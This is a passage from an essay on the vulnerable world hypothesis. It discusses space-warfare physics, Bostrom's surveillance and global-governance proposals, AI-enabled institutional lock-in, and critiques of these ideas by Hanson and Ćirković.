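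Stone's list of threats also includes self-replicating armed spacecraft, ideas that spread and ruin whoever encounters them, and faster-than-light travel. In a sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone estimates a 20 to 70 percent chance, "depending on the day", that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilization.

Ordinary weapons may favor the defense at interstellar distances. MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought find this plausible enough to worry that whoever claims a star system first could keep it indefinitely. A laser beam gives no warning, but nobody can redirect it after firing, as the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours points out in a discussion of war in space. An attacker ten light-years away sees a target as it was ten years ago, and the beam takes another ten years to arrive. Over those 20 years, a habitat that changed its speed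 by 10 meters a second could end up more than 6 million kilometers from its expected position. The beam would also spread. At that distance, infrared light from a mirror 10 kilometers wide would cover a disk almost twice as wide as the Earth.

According to Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), invaders can launch their ships with equipment at home but must carry all the fuel they need to stop. If the ships travel at half the speed of light and their engines expel exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, each tonne that arrives requires 243 tonnes at launch.

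Attackers who only want to destroy a target don't need to slow down when they reach it. A one-kilogram projectile at half the speed of light carries about as much energy as 3 million tonnes of TNT. Fired from ten light-years away, it would take 20 years to arrive, and defenders who saw the launch would have ten years to prepare. At 99 percent of the speed of light, they would have about five weeks. Planets and very large structures around stars can't dodge. Distance gives much less protection within the solar system. Rendall quotes the political scientist Daniel Deudney's warning that beam weapons might cross the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles cross the Earth.

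These claims vary greatly in how much physics supports them:

| Danger | Supported by tested physics | Speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum decay | No warning can travel faster than light | That the vacuum is metastable and that people could trigger its decay |
| Strangelets | Strange quarks exist | That strange matter is stable and can have a negative charge |
| Interstellar beams | Light takes years to arrive and spreads on the way | How large the mirrors and how mobile the targets would be |
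| Fast projectiles | Their energy, and the fuel an invader needs to stop | Whether defenders could detect and block them |
| Self-replicating warships | No known law forbids them | That they could defeat prepared defenders |
| Faster-than-light attack | Nothing; relativity appears to rule it out | All of it |

Stone now expects basic physics to give defense the advantage in space. That makes conquest less likely but does not protect against vacuum decay, which requires no ships and could start by accident in a laboratory.

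### Why Bostrom looks to policing and governance

If no defense exists, the only option is to prevent the disaster. Bostrom considers four ways to do this: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He expects little from the first two. Restricting specific technologies can delay particular dangers, but someone else may make the discovery later. Secrecy has the same weakness, and controls on materials fail when the ingredients are widely available.

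Changing people's motives does little to prevent destruction by individuals. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would destroy civilization, his "apocalyptic residual", might reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent. The reduction is small because nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one such person to cause devastation, or a thousand, or a million. That uncertainty spans three to six tenfold ranges. If each range is equally likely, halving the number of such people covers only about 0.3 of one range, or 5 to 10 percent of the total.

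Motives matter more when only a few states have the dangerous capability. Bostrom notes that a first-strike advantage would be much less frightening if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. When the danger comes from many small harmful acts, the temptation may be too strong for better motives to overcome. He guesses that half of the world's people might join in for a gain of less than 1 percent of their income. If greater altruism raised that threshold from 1 to 2 percent, it would prevent disaster only if the gain fell between those two figures.

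Preventive policing means being able to stop individuals and small groups before they act, with extremely high reliability. Bostrom illustrates what this could involve with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a device around the neck, given the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag", with cameras and microphones that upload encrypted recordings. AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive and send suspicious cases to human "freedom officers", who can question the wearer or dispatch police or a drone. Software blurs intimate images, and both AI systems and people watch the officers for abuse.

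Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, it could cover the world for less than 1 percent of global output. That would be about $1.1 trillion a year, close to the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the total cost of 20 years of American missile defense. The $140 is an assumed future price, not a forecast, and Bostrom thinks savings on crime might pay for the system.

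Making the system reliable would be harder. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon and that no punishment would deter them. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each tried once and the system stopped 99.9 percent of them, eight would succeed. Civilization could survive the loss of eight cities, but not eight releases of a pathogen that killed billions each time. Reducing the expected number of successes to 0.01 would require the system to miss no more than about 1 attempt in 800,000. The system would also accuse many innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one wearer in 10,000 each day, officers would have 800,000 false alarms a day.

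Policing can't restrain the governments that run it. Better policing alone might make war worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that could tax and conscript their people effectively. For wars between states, and for countries that refuse to police their own people, Bostrom proposes global governance strong enough to settle the most dangerous disputes. It could order states to dismantle a weapon, inspect them as intrusively as necessary, and perhaps keep a small arsenal in case a state cheated. He thinks policing and global governance together could stabilize most vulnerabilities.

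Bostrom also worries that a surveillance system would take years to build, while the warning before a dangerous discovery spread might last only days. The superpowers tried for several decades to remove an obvious nuclear danger and failed, although the arms race cost them more than $10 trillion. He therefore suggests that governments might build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that this would make "turnkey totalitarianism" possible.

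### What technological maturity changes

Technologies for watching people, enforcing rules and shaping motives would mature along with weapons. A mature civilization might therefore have left the semi-anarchic default condition long ago, and could live safely with vulnerabilities that would destroy the present world. But people who wanted to hide would have mature technology too. Prevention would be harder against something like Bostrom's "easy nukes", which need only metal, glass and a battery, than against projects that need enormous machines or the energy of a star, which are hard to conceal.

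Prevention must also last. Human institutions usually decay because leaders die, successors want different things, subjects rebel or rivals invade. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do all the work of human minds could remove these causes. An institution could store several digital copies of its goals and correct errors by majority vote. If each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted between checks, the chance that most are corrupted is about 0.03 percent with three copies and less than 1 in a billion with eleven.

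A written goal can still be ambiguous, which is why judges have to interpret old constitutions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest preserving AI systems that understand what the founders meant, and restarting the original versions whenever a new question arises. Other AI systems could do the institution's work and check one another, and the institution could restore any whose values had drifted. If it also had enough military and economic power that no rival could overthrow it, they think it could pursue its goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

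Adding copies and checks could keep reducing the chance of failure, perhaps fast enough to keep the total risk over all time small, which lasting safety requires. But this assumes that failures are independent. More copies would not help if they all shared a flaw, or if the founders had described their goals badly. The argument also assumes that people can build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given, and that somebody gains overwhelming power, so it shows how prevention could be stable without showing that anyone will achieve it.

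The same method could apply across interstellar distances, where an order might take 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Stone's sequel suggests sending the same AI systems to every star, so that settlements behave alike without waiting for instructions. Another suggestion is to limit the resources each civilization may own and give a stronger enforcer the power to stop anyone who exceeds the limit. Stone accepts that such an enforcer would be in tension with freedom, and could become corrupt or start the catastrophe itself. If advanced civilizations agreed that nobody should risk destroying the universe, they would need much less enforcement.

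### Tyranny and permanent mistakes

The most obvious objection is that these institutions could themselves become the catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, people might never be able to try anything else. He even describes a new vulnerability that control technology could create. Rulers who need their subjects as workers and soldiers have a reason not to kill them, but AI police and robot labor could remove that reason. (He thinks such rulers would also have less to gain from mass killing, since they would already be secure and rich.)

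Bostrom only partly answers these objections. Engineers could design a surveillance system to operate only with the permission of several independent groups and to show each official only the information they needed. Building one carefully in peaceful times might also keep frightened governments from building a crueler one in a crisis. He limits his case to preventing disputes that could devastate civilization and acts that almost everyone opposes. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and for the near term he suggests narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories.

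Making an institution permanent makes its mistakes more harmful. If the rulers of 1700 could have fixed their values forever, they would have preserved slavery. A permanent ban on one kind of experiment would do much less damage if it turned out to be unnecessary, but an institution powerful enough to enforce that ban everywhere could also enforce other bans.

In 2018, the economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom that people who look for overlooked benefits of stronger governance should look equally hard for overlooked drawbacks. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, Hanson compares a world government to a person whose mood changes every month. To live 83 years, that person must go about a thousand months without a suicidal mood. Likewise, a world government would have no rivals that could save civilization from its worst decision.

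Whether Hanson's point is decisive depends on how far the damage can spread. Suppose any government has a 1 percent chance per century of adopting a ruinous policy. Under a single world government, civilization has a 1 percent chance of ruin per century. If ten independent governments can ruin only themselves, civilization is far safer, because all ten would have to fail. But if any one of them can destroy everybody, the risk rises to almost 10 percent per century. Division therefore protects people against bad government but leaves them more exposed to weapons that no defense can stop, and a civilization might face both dangers at once.

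Ćirković objects that repression creates the people it is supposed to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears that surveillance will gradually become more totalitarian and radicalize more people, which will then seem to justify more surveillance. He would rather reduce totalitarianism and help radicalized people recover, though he accepts that something like the Panopticon might be necessary if the world were unlucky enough.

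His evidence is a novel and a body of scholarship on totalitarian movements, neither of which measures how many people repression turns toward mass destruction. That number matters, because a system that stopped 99.9 percent of attackers would still prevent most attacks even if it doubled the number of attackers. But the government already knew about Ye Wenjie. It had brought her into a secret military base because it needed her skills, and she sent her message with the base's transmitter. A worldwide system of control would need a great many skilled people in positions of trust, and some of them might turn against it because of how it had treated them.
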